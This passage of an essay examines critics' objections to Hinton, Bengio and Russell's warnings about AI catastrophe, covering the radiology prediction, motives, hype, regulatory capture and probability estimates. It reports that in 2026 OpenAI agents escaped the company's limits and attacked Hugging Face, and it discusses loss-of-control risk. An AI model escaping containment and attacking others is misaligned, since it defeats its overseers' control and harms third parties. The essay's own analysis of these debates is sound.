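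After Hinton's Nobel Prize, the computer scientist and blogger Philip Greenspun put the two remarks together in *The smartest person in the world says that AI will end civilization*. His sarcastic summary is that humanity is doomed and should vote for bigger government in the meantime. He is right that a prize in physics gives no authority on who should own computers, and Hinton's view on that deserves no more weight than anyone else's. But Greenspun also invites readers to dismiss the danger because of Hinton's politics, and he gives no evidence that those politics led to the warning.

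A more substantial criticism, made by both Cantrill and Huang, is that existing law, particularly on product liability, can already hold AI companies responsible for the harm they cause. Cantrill says that Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has made this point more thoroughly. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Bengio's own proposals include compulsory liability insurance. But liability takes effect only after the harm, and it deters a company only from damage that it could pay for and that leaves somebody able to sue. These limits are a good reason to want proof of safety before release only if a catastrophe is a real possibility, so the argument about regulation depends on the argument about AI's risks.

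Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits, though he supports investment in safety research. Hinton would agree with much of this. In October 2026 he told the podcaster Nayeema Raza that AI would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it because of the risks. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, says that he now favours a process like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, in which developers would have to submit evidence of safety for independent assessment before release. He had heard the idea the month before at the Senate briefing, which left him slightly more hopeful about politicians, though he observed that the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI. He does not speak as a policy expert here, but his remarks are more specific than anything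 he offered in 2023.

Bengio's 2023 essay lists policy work that began well before his change of mind. He took part in the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI from 2017 and 2018, then led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, from 2020 to 2022. He also worked with UNESCO on gaps in AI governance. Russell and Bengio testified about AI regulation to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

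All three scientists co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a *Science* article that warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of control. Their co-authors included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which is roughly what Cantrill asks for, at least in law and human behaviour. Critics therefore have to say what is wrong with the proposed licensing scheme, though none of this makes the scientists' proposals right, and experience of committees is not evidence that such a scheme would work.

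### The charge of partisanship

Hinton has made it easy for critics to portray him as a partisan. On 13 October 2026 the *Guardian* published his insult to Donald Trump, and the same day the progressive news site Common Dreams ran it as a headline, *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026). A week later, at a science festival in Tenerife, he warned of a "fascist drift" in Silicon Valley and said that a Trump victory in the midterm elections would end American democracy, according to Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026). In November the Chinese site 观察者网 published *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a translation of his interview with the American broadcaster Margaret Hoover. The headline quotes the claim that China understands AI much more deeply than the US government does.

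Some of Hinton's political remarks are closer to his expertise than others. In June he told Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, that Trump was doing everything he could to undermine American science. His reason was that revolutionary ideas typically come from graduate students at leading universities, and the government was making it harder for foreign students to come. Hinton built his 2012 network with two graduate students, so he can speak about this from experience, but he has no such experience to draw on when he talks about the future of American elections.

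Partisanship would weaken his warning about AI if it made him likely to give that warning whether or not the danger was real. The timing is evidence against this, since he began warning in May 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and his account of how networks share what they learn doesn't depend on party politics. A listener has better reason to discount what he says about the Trump administration's handling of AI. He may have been right when he told Hoover that it was absurd to let AI companies regulate themselves, but he would probably have disliked the administration's policy whatever its merits.

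### The radiologists

Hinton's critics most often cite a prediction he made at a machine learning conference in Toronto in late 2016. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, and said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists. He allowed that it might take ten years, but said there were plenty of radiologists already.

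The economist Joshua Gans was there and remembers the extraordinary confidence of the statement. Bengio was on stage too, along with Richard Sutton, another leading AI researcher, and neither objected. Gans finds the logic understandable because deep learning had just become much better at recognising images. He separates the prediction that machines would get better at the task from the recommendation that medical schools stop training people to do it.

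Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by another 26% over the next 30 years. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which shows that employers still need them. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, says demand rose by 26% over the decade, though oddly this is the same figure as the college's 30-year forecast. In November 2026 Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, made the same point using a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay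 Area. This is weaker evidence, because technicians operate the scanners and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the results.

Bad advice from a famous scientist can do harm. Arjun Byju, a trainee radiologist, was in college when Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He recalls in The New Republic that many articles in the following years announced the end of radiology. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would now have fewer radiologists than they need.

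Whether the prediction has failed depends on how one reads it. Cantrill says Hinton predicted that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, but Hinton said only that machines would do better than radiologists and might need ten years. A commenter in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* put the end of the ten years at November 2026. By 2026 AI had changed radiologists' work. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation. But she warns that a doctor cannot safely delegate a task without knowing it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection programs can even slow radiologists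 down, because somebody has to work out which detections are false. So even the narrow prediction, that machines would be better at reading scans, was wrong at five years and is hard to defend at ten.

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected a combination of AI and radiologists to interpret most scans. In an interview a year later, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. His correction is honest but a little generous to himself, because he had advised against training radiologists at all, and he should not have given advice about a whole profession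 if he had only image analysis in mind.

Cantrill's explanation of the error is persuasive. Hinton knew what networks could do with pictures but did not consider the rest of a radiologist's job. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, treats the mistake as evidence against "AI doomerism" in general. Marcus does the same in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, where he features the quotation prominently in a collection of AI hype. The mistake is good evidence against Hinton's forecasts about jobs, and against any short deadline he announces with confidence, as he has done recently. He told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that people had "a couple of years" to adapt to what he called alien beings. He told Hoover that he used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years off, but that insiders at the big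 technology companies now feared it within a few years. That forecast rests partly on what he has heard from people whose employers have an interest in the answer.

The radiology error is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves, because that question doesn't depend on how hospitals employ doctors. The scientists have also underestimated AI progress, and Bengio had to drastically shorten his estimate of the time to human-level AI in 2023. According to Puresource News, Hinton told a conference in New York in mid-2026 that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. AI systems have since proved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so if that forecast is wrong, it is probably too slow.

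### Warnings once called science fiction

The scientists can point to a warning that has come true. In 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped the limits the company had set for them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Constantin notes that the *Guardian* presented this attack alongside Hinton's reply to Huang, in which Hinton said that what once sounded like fiction had all happened.

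Cantrill says that security experts will quickly point out that the escape depended on "a pedestrian failure of containment", meaning that people at OpenAI made an ordinary mistake. Better security might have prevented the attack, but this does little to answer Hinton. The scientists said that capable systems might act against their developers' wishes when they had the opportunity, and careless people will keep providing opportunities. The incident shows why both kinds of expert are necessary, since a security specialist can explain how the barrier failed and an AI researcher is better placed to explain why the agents went through it.

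Hinton's "all" is nevertheless an overstatement, as Huang's was. Agents have escaped and attacked another company, but none has taken over anything that people could not take back. Their attack makes one step in the argument more credible, but not the later ones. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that the systems of the time were not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bengio says whatever will frighten people most.

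The critics' forecasts have fared no better. Marx wrote in 2024 that Hinton had acknowledged that most experts recently thought the threat "just science fiction", and added that this was "still the case today". That opinion remains defensible about extinction, but it stopped being defensible in less than two years about machines that act against their makers' intentions.

Greenspun tried to show how far AI had to go by asking a chatbot how long it would take to pay off the US national debt at $1 million a day. The answer was badly wrong. He worked out in his head that paying off $170 billion, the cost of one programme of student loan forgiveness, would take 170,000 days, or about 500 years, and the whole debt is far larger. He wrote that Hinton was therefore saying AI would go from failing at arithmetic to destroying everyone in 20 years. A reader put the question to a newer model and posted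 its answer of about 33 million days, or 90,000 years, under the article. That answer is correct for a debt of $33 trillion, and Greenspun's example was already out of date when he published it.

Marcus made a more careful forecast in 2025. He accepted that AI would be valuable to scientists but highly doubted that it would conceive and carry out Nobel-worthy work on its own in the next few years. He said this would not "magically change next year", given that AI still could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are work of the highest order, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize. His forecast may yet hold in the laboratory sciences, and people still choose most of the problems. Hinton, for example, told Raza that he had given a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which designed and ran the experiments in minutes instead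 of a week. According to 虎嗅网, choosing the question and interpreting the result still depended on his decades of research.

These forecasts show that Hinton tends to be too confident about when AI will change a profession, and that several of his critics have been too confident about what AI will not be able to do. They cannot establish who is the better forecaster, because there are only a few on each side and opponents chose them for being striking. Someone who rejects Hinton's warning because of his forecast about radiologists should also stop relying on Marx and Greenspun about the limits of AI.

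### Which experts know about which links

No single discipline covers the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The RAND team avoided predictions about AI, and AI researchers have no training in epidemics. Bengio admits in his 2023 essay that AI researchers' conclusions about the future are less certain than their usual ones. They normally run controlled experiments first, he writes, but nobody has any experience of machines more capable than people, so they have to reason more as social scientists do.

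Levy's objection to experts who trespass on other fields therefore applies to anyone who judges the whole question of AI catastrophe, including those who call the danger absurd. Dividing the argument into steps, as Goldman suggests, lets a listener ask who has expertise on each one.

| Link in the argument | Who knows most about it | How far the three scientists' expertise reaches |
|---|---|---|
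| AI systems become far more capable | AI researchers | Directly, though their dates have often been wrong |
| Capable systems pursue goals that people did not intend | AI researchers | Directly; it is Russell's main subject |
| Developers fail to contain or correct them | AI researchers and computer security experts | In part |
| The systems gain the means to do enormous harm | Experts on disease, weapons, infrastructure and persuasion | Hardly at all |
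| Governments and companies fail to prevent it | Political scientists, economists and lawyers | Through Bengio's and Russell's policy experience, but not through their research |

The scientists' testimony is most useful on the first two links, where most people outside the field can say the least, and least useful on the fourth, where Cantrill is right to advise asking somebody else.

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of testimony combine. Suppose a listener guesses that there is a 10% chance that developers will build a system that seeks control and escapes them, and a 20% chance that such a system would then cause a catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe by this route is 10% of 20%, or 2%. If AI researchers persuade her to raise the first figure to 40%, the result is 8%. If specialists in disease and weapons then persuade her to lower the second figure to 5%, the result falls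 back to 2%. If she instead followed a critic's advice to ignore the AI researchers because they are not virologists, the first figure would stay at her original guess of 10%.

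## The charges of guilt, age and hype

A scientist can know a subject well and still warn about it for bad reasons. Critics have said that Hinton warns out of guilt, that the cause gives him something to do in his old age, and that talk of extinction helps technology companies advertise their products and keep out competitors. Listeners can't observe a speaker's motives directly, but they can check whether what he said, when he started saying it and who profited are consistent with the charge.

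### Regret

The guilt charge goes back to Hinton's interview with the *New York Times* of 1 May 2023. He found it hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using AI for bad things, and he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Fortune (2023) reported this as regret for his life's work. At the end of May, Bengio told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field, and added, "You could say I feel lost." Fortune ran Eleanor Pringle's article about him under a headline saying that he had regrets over his life's work. He was certainly questioning it, but in the remarks Pringle quotes, he came closest to regret when he made a comparison with climate change. He said it would be better if people had not put so much carbon in the atmosphere, but they should see what they can do now.

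Hinton has since distinguished regret from guilt. In Stockholm for the Nobel ceremony in December 2024, he said he had no "guilty regret", meaning regret for something he knew to be wrong when he did it. According to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances but wished he had thought about safety earlier. He drew the same distinction a year later in TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025), explaining that he had expected AI to be mainly good. He also said that science would have had to wait a long time without Newton or Einstein, whereas his own absence might have delayed AI by "a week or two".

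A denial of guilt proves little, since people are poor judges of their own motives. But guilt cannot explain how Hinton came to believe that AI is dangerous, because he would feel guilty about having built it only if he already believed that. A weaker and fairer charge is that guilt might explain why he spends his retirement on the subject, and might make him slow to accept reassuring evidence.

Other critics suspect vanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen revived John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Hinton's claim that his absence would have delayed the field by only a "week or two" is evidence against this theory, because someone who wanted the credit would have exaggerated his part. The claim is also hard to believe. In The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a podcast interview with Steven Bartlett,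 he said that he had pushed neural networks for about 50 years because so few people believed in them, and that the best students came to him because few good universities had groups working on them. In a field that small, his absence would have caused a longer delay. He probably understates his part, which suited him because the interviewer had just asked whether he felt responsible for putting humanity in danger.

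### Old age

In May 2026 LeCun discussed his disagreement with Hinton and Bengio on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in the episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). He suggested that Hinton could declare victory, retire and lecture on the dangers of AI. LeCun and Hinton are old friends, and LeCun was once Hinton's postdoc, so the remark may be partly teasing.

Much of it matches what Hinton says about himself. He told Bartlett that he left Google mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, that he had done "a very bad job" of retiring, and that his main mission now was to warn people. The part about victory fits less well. In an interview published in full in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he said that his mission in life had always been to understand how the brain learns, and that he had "sort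 of failed at that".

The remark counts against Hinton's warning only if it means that he took up the warning to occupy his retirement, but by his own account he changed his mind while he was still doing research. He was trying to run large language models on analogue hardware, which would use much less energy, and the work made him realise how much better digital systems are at sharing what they learn. Around the same time ChatGPT came out, and a Google system called PaLM explained why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding. He described the period to Bartlett as "a eureka month or two". Explaining a joke may not show as much as he thinks, but that is a disagreement about neural networks rather than his retirement. Hinton gave this account two years afterwards, so he may have remembered events as neater than they were, though the point about sharing was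 already among the reasons he gave in May 2023.

Critics can also use age to question a scientist's competence, and some of Hinton's own remarks support them. He told Bartlett that by the end of his time at Google he was finding it harder to program and was making many more mistakes. He told Zhao, at 77, that he was a bit old for further research. A listener could reasonably infer that he knows less about the inner workings of the newest systems than a younger researcher who works on them daily, but it would be a stretch to conclude that he can no longer follow an argument about what happens when many copies of a network share their knowledge.

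Age doesn't separate the two camps either. Bengio was 59 when he signed the extinction statement, and LeCun was 65 when he made the remark about retirement. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is 70, and he dismisses Hinton's warnings as science fiction in Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026).

### Silence at Google

In the week Hinton's departure from Google became public, Meredith Whittaker called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour", a jibe about both age and guilt. Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the private messaging app, and used to work at Google. Her underlying complaint, set out in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, is specific and mostly checkable.

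From 2017 Whittaker helped organise Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, and the company says she chose to go. In 2020, by Fast Company's account, Google fired Timnit Gebru for refusing to withdraw a paper about the harm AI does to marginalised people. Whittaker said she had not seen Hinton at the rallies, and that he did not voice support when the company began to retaliate. She argued that staying silent at such moments tacitly endorses a workplace that punishes people for raising concerns. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

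Hinton had given a partial answer on CNN, saying that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker agreed that this was true if "personal ease is your metric", but thought speaking out after leaving was less effective, because employees who stay can refuse together to do the work. She also responded to his remark that such harms were less "existentially serious", saying that they are existential for the people who suffer them.

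Whittaker seems to be right on the main point, since Hinton's answers explain his silence and do not deny it. He gave a fuller explanation to Bartlett in 2025, saying that Google would have let him speak about safety, but that people who work for a big company censor themselves because it feels wrong to say things that would damage it. This is candid, but it does not reflect well on him in the Gebru case. It does not show that he hid a fear of extinction for ten years, because he developed that fear only at the end of that period. Neither he nor Whittaker pointed out that if a man as secure as Hinton held back out of loyalty, the silence of other researchers at AI companies is poor evidence that they see no danger.

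Whittaker went further and imagined Hinton thinking that he has millions of dollars and investments in many AI start-ups, that present harms do not affect him, and that he fears only a machine that would displace powerful men like himself. She invented all of this except his stake in Cohere.

Her criticism of listeners who judge by fame was stronger. She said that the people who raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI were generally women, particularly women of colour, yet the public took notice when it heard from "the father". Anyone who defers to Hinton because of his research record also had some reason to listen to Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models before companies turned them into popular products.

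These criticisms are harder to apply to Bengio, who spoke about present harms for years before he spoke about extinction. He had advised Microsoft but was never on its staff. Hinton's position has also changed. He told Zhao that the risks from people misusing AI are more urgent than the risk of a takeover, and he told Bartlett that he talks mainly about takeover because many people doubt that the risk is real.

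### What Hinton gave up and what he kept

Many people remember Hinton's departure from Google as a resignation in protest. The *New York Times* implied that he had left to criticise Google, and he replied on Twitter the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces the post. He later told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75, and had only timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the newspaper. Google had encouraged him to stay and do whatever he liked on AI safety.

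So he sacrificed little by resigning, which makes his resignation weaker evidence of sincerity than a large sacrifice would have been. Supporters who cite it as though he had thrown away a career overstate what he gave up.

Money better explains why Hinton joined Google than why he left. He told The Diary Of A CEO that he has a son with learning difficulties and wanted several million dollars to be sure his son would never end up on the street. An academic salary would not provide that much, and neither did an online course he taught to earn more. So when he was 65, he and two students auctioned their company, and Google bought it. He used his Nobel money to set up a prize for young researchers at the main conference on neural networks, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*.

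His savings are in shares, though he did not say in which companies. He said he had spread the money between three Canadian banks, in case a cyberattack brought one of them down and the attacker sold the shares it held. He called this one of the few places where fear of AI had radically changed what he does. The precaution is small, but it suggests that his fear is sincere, because people do not usually rearrange their children's money to keep up a pretence.

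He has gained attention. Interviewers seek him out constantly, and a critic may fairly point out that they would do so less if he said everything was fine. But attention is a weak explanation for his view, since LeCun gets plenty of it for saying the opposite.

### Alarm as advertising

The hype charge is about a warning's effect as well as its motive. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads the exaggerated claims of a technology's promoters. Some critics of social media, for example, believed the companies' claims that they could steer people's behaviour, then denounced them for doing it. This made the critics' story more alarming, but it also gave the companies free publicity for a power they may not have had. In the same way, warning that an AI product might end the world makes the product sound worth investing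 in.

*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, in Popular Science, reported two criticisms of the extinction statement published in May 2023. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!", which he called a form of bluffing, but he also said that most of the signatories meant well.

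"Self-serving" fits some signatories much better than others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had AI products to sell. Hinton had just retired, and Bengio and Russell were professors. Vinsel's idea is more useful than Baker's against these three scientists, because a person can spread hype in good faith and advertise AI without meaning to.

That version holds only if the claims are exaggerated. If AI is as powerful as Hinton says, he is describing it, not hyping it. A critic who alleges "criti-hype" therefore has to show, with evidence about AI, that the claims are exaggerated, and this has become harder. In May 2023 O'Brien reported that people were worried about hype over superhuman machines "which don't yet exist", but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that phrase look dated.

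It is also odd for a company to advertise a product by saying that it could kill the customers. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down their dangers, because alarm brings lawsuits and regulation. Jordan suggests that AI executives might still benefit from such warnings. When Cerf interviewed him in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and he predicted that they would excuse a bad quarter by telling shareholders that they were busy saving humanity. His prediction is a guess, but it at least concerns people with shares to sell.

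Jordan distinguished among the people who warn of AI catastrophe. He described businessmen selling a technology, a Nobel laureate "operating in the realm of science fiction", and a young researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. He partly exempted Bengio, who in his view does work that bears directly on safety. This is more careful than calling the whole subject marketing, but his account of Hinton is inaccurate. He said Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, then copy it and combine what the copies learn. Hinton does make the argument about copies, but he told Bartlett that nobody knows for sure how the brain works.

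LeCun made a simpler version of the charge in May 2026, when he said "Don't listen to CEOs" because they have a vested interest in talking up the power of what they sell. Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* that he was speaking mainly about forecasts of mass unemployment, and that he advised people to listen to economists. This is good advice, and anyone who follows it should discount both Altman's warnings about extinction and Jensen Huang's reassurances. They would still have to answer Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who are not chief executives of technology companies. LeCun also said that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Angelo knew of no research on how warnings about lost jobs affect such students, and the same may be true of warnings about extinction.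 If LeCun is right, the scientists should take more care over how they speak to young people, but that would not make their warnings false.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In late October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to bring about strict regulation and shut down competition. As in other industries, a large firm can pay for the audits, lawyers and licences that a new rule requires, while a start-up, or a group that gives its model away, may not be able to. Ng wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear was that overhyped risks such as extinction would let lobbyists obtain rules that suppress open-source software.

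LeCun, who was still at Meta, first joked that at least one big company was publishing its models and not lying about existential risk. He then distanced himself from Ng's word. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", but that they were wrong, exaggerated the danger, and had a superiority complex that made them think AI was safe only in their own hands. He has kept to this view. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Critics cannot consistently make both this charge and Ng's charge of dishonesty against the same executive, because a deluded person believes what he says.

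Hinton replied to Ng on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies. He was about to retire anyway, which weakens this answer. A better answer is that he has invested in Cohere, a much smaller rival of the largest laboratories, so rules that kept smaller companies out would cost him money.

The scientists' proposals are also evidence that they are not lobbying for the largest AI companies. In the same month, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. The more a company spent on AI research and development, the more it would have to spend on safety.

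However, companies can capture regulation without the scientists' consent. Lobbyists can quote sincere professors, and the licences that Bengio wants could favour established firms whatever he intends. The effect depends largely on which systems need a licence. A licence for only the most advanced systems would spare nearly all start-ups, but it could still stop a company from publishing a very large model for anyone to use, which is the practice Ng wants to protect. Ng's concern is therefore a serious objection to some proposals, even though nothing supports the charge of lying when critics extend it from companies to Hinton, Bengio or Russell.

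### What each side stands to gain

Bengio has a larger financial interest than his admirers tend to notice. He has no company to sell, but LawZero would struggle to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from governments if people stopped thinking AI was dangerous. (Critics also say that LawZero's private donors tie him to effective altruism, which is a charge about his affiliations.) The money cannot have caused his alarm, because he had been warning about AI for two years before he founded LawZero. But the need for funding could make it harder for him to announce that he had been wrong.

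LeCun's financial interest is at least as great. His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Capacity. Its alternative to language models is "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising about a billion dollars for his own approach while warning that the laboratories betting on language models faced a "big bubble explosion". Again, his opinion on AI risk predates the company. In 2019 he co-wrote an article in *Scientific American* saying that people "dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover". He already worked for Facebook then, however, so he already had a financial interest in the subject.

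| Speaker | Interest | What the interest favours saying |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Stake in Cohere; savings in shares; public attention | The stake favours reassurance; attention rewards any striking claim |
| Bengio | Funding for LawZero | AI is dangerous, and research can make it safer |
| Russell | Funding for his Berkeley centre | The same |
| Heads of AI laboratories | Sales and investment | AI is very powerful, and their own company can handle it |
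| Huang | Sales of Nvidia's chips | The danger is small, and nobody should slow the building of data centres |
| LeCun | AMI Labs | Language models are a dead end, and a different design will be better and safer |

Hinton is the only person in the table whose statements clearly go against his financial interests. Huang is at the other extreme, because his dismissal of Hinton's predictions serves his interest in selling chips. He could still be right, but a listener who discounts Bengio because of LawZero should discount Huang more.

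LeCun gains if investors believe that language models are limited, and he has also called them "intrinsically unsafe". He does not obviously gain from saying that nobody need worry about extinction, though his investors presumably prefer that to a warning.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The last part of the hype charge, that talk of catastrophe distracts from AI's present harms, would matter even if everyone's motives were pure. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In May of that year, Aidan Gomez of the company Cohere similarly told O'Brien that talk of extinction was harmful to pragmatic work on policy. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied to such criticism that it would be reckless to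 ignore present harms and also reckless to attend only to them.

The claim could mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between the groups.

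Participants then rated whether AI could cause several kinds of outcome, how likely each was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read about it should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how their ratings differed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance.

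| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Difference after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
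| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, so inattention alone does not explain the absence of distraction.

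The only result that supports the critics is a 0.42-point fall in the impact people expected from immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures for the third experiment imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a drop as large as the earlier one unlikely. However, the two experiments differed, because half of the participants in the second were British and each rated one statement per category instead of all of them.

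People in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though a catastrophe for humanity would be worse than biased decisions or misinformation. This suggests that they were rating general seriousness rather than comparing scale. The impact question, on which the critics came closest to a result, may therefore be the least informative of the three measures.

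Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing interviews with Hinton for three years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The distraction claim can also be about institutions, and the experiments have little bearing on that version. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a legislature can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation cannot give the same money to both research on extinction and research on discrimination. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reservation about Hoes and Gilardi's results and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI have obscured documented harms. This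 is closer to Mitchell and Whittaker's complaint, which was about whom companies and governments listen to.

Evidence that institutions have neglected present harms would not show that warnings about extinction caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction claim as an argument and questions each causal step. One premise is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both, and that the rush of investment then made people more worried about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms, a criticism that again applies more to the companies than to the professors. In May 2023, when the alarm was new, the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to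 discuss both near-term and long-term risks, but one meeting doesn't show where money and attention went afterwards. To find out, researchers would need to compare grants, hearings and officials' time before and after the warnings began.

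## The charge of inconsistent and unscientific probabilities

Listeners may doubt Hinton's and Bengio's probability estimates even if they trust their motives. Hinton has put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, at 10% to 20% and at more than 50%, and he has called such figures a "wild guess". This makes him seem to contradict himself or make the numbers up. In September 2026 Jensen Huang said that Hinton's estimate had no basis in science.

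### What Hinton and Bengio have said

The table lists their main public estimates, along with some remarks that people could mistake for estimates.

| Speaker | When and where | Figure or wording | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | March 2023, CBS | "not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| Hinton | Late 2023 | 10% | Extinction | 30 years, if AI is not "strongly regulated" |
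| Hinton | June 2024, public question session | More than 50% in his own view; 10% to 20% allowing for other people's views | "The existential threat" | None given |
| Hinton | December 2024, BBC radio | 10% to 20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| Hinton | April 2025, CBS | 10% to 20%, a "wild guess" | AI takes control | None given |
| Hinton | 2025, public interview | 20% | Catastrophic outcomes | 20 years |
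| Hinton | August 2026, CNN | Such estimates are a "wild guess" | Catastrophe in general | None given |
| Hinton | 9 September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | 10% is not unreasonable; 1% would be silly | AI kills everyone | About 10 years |
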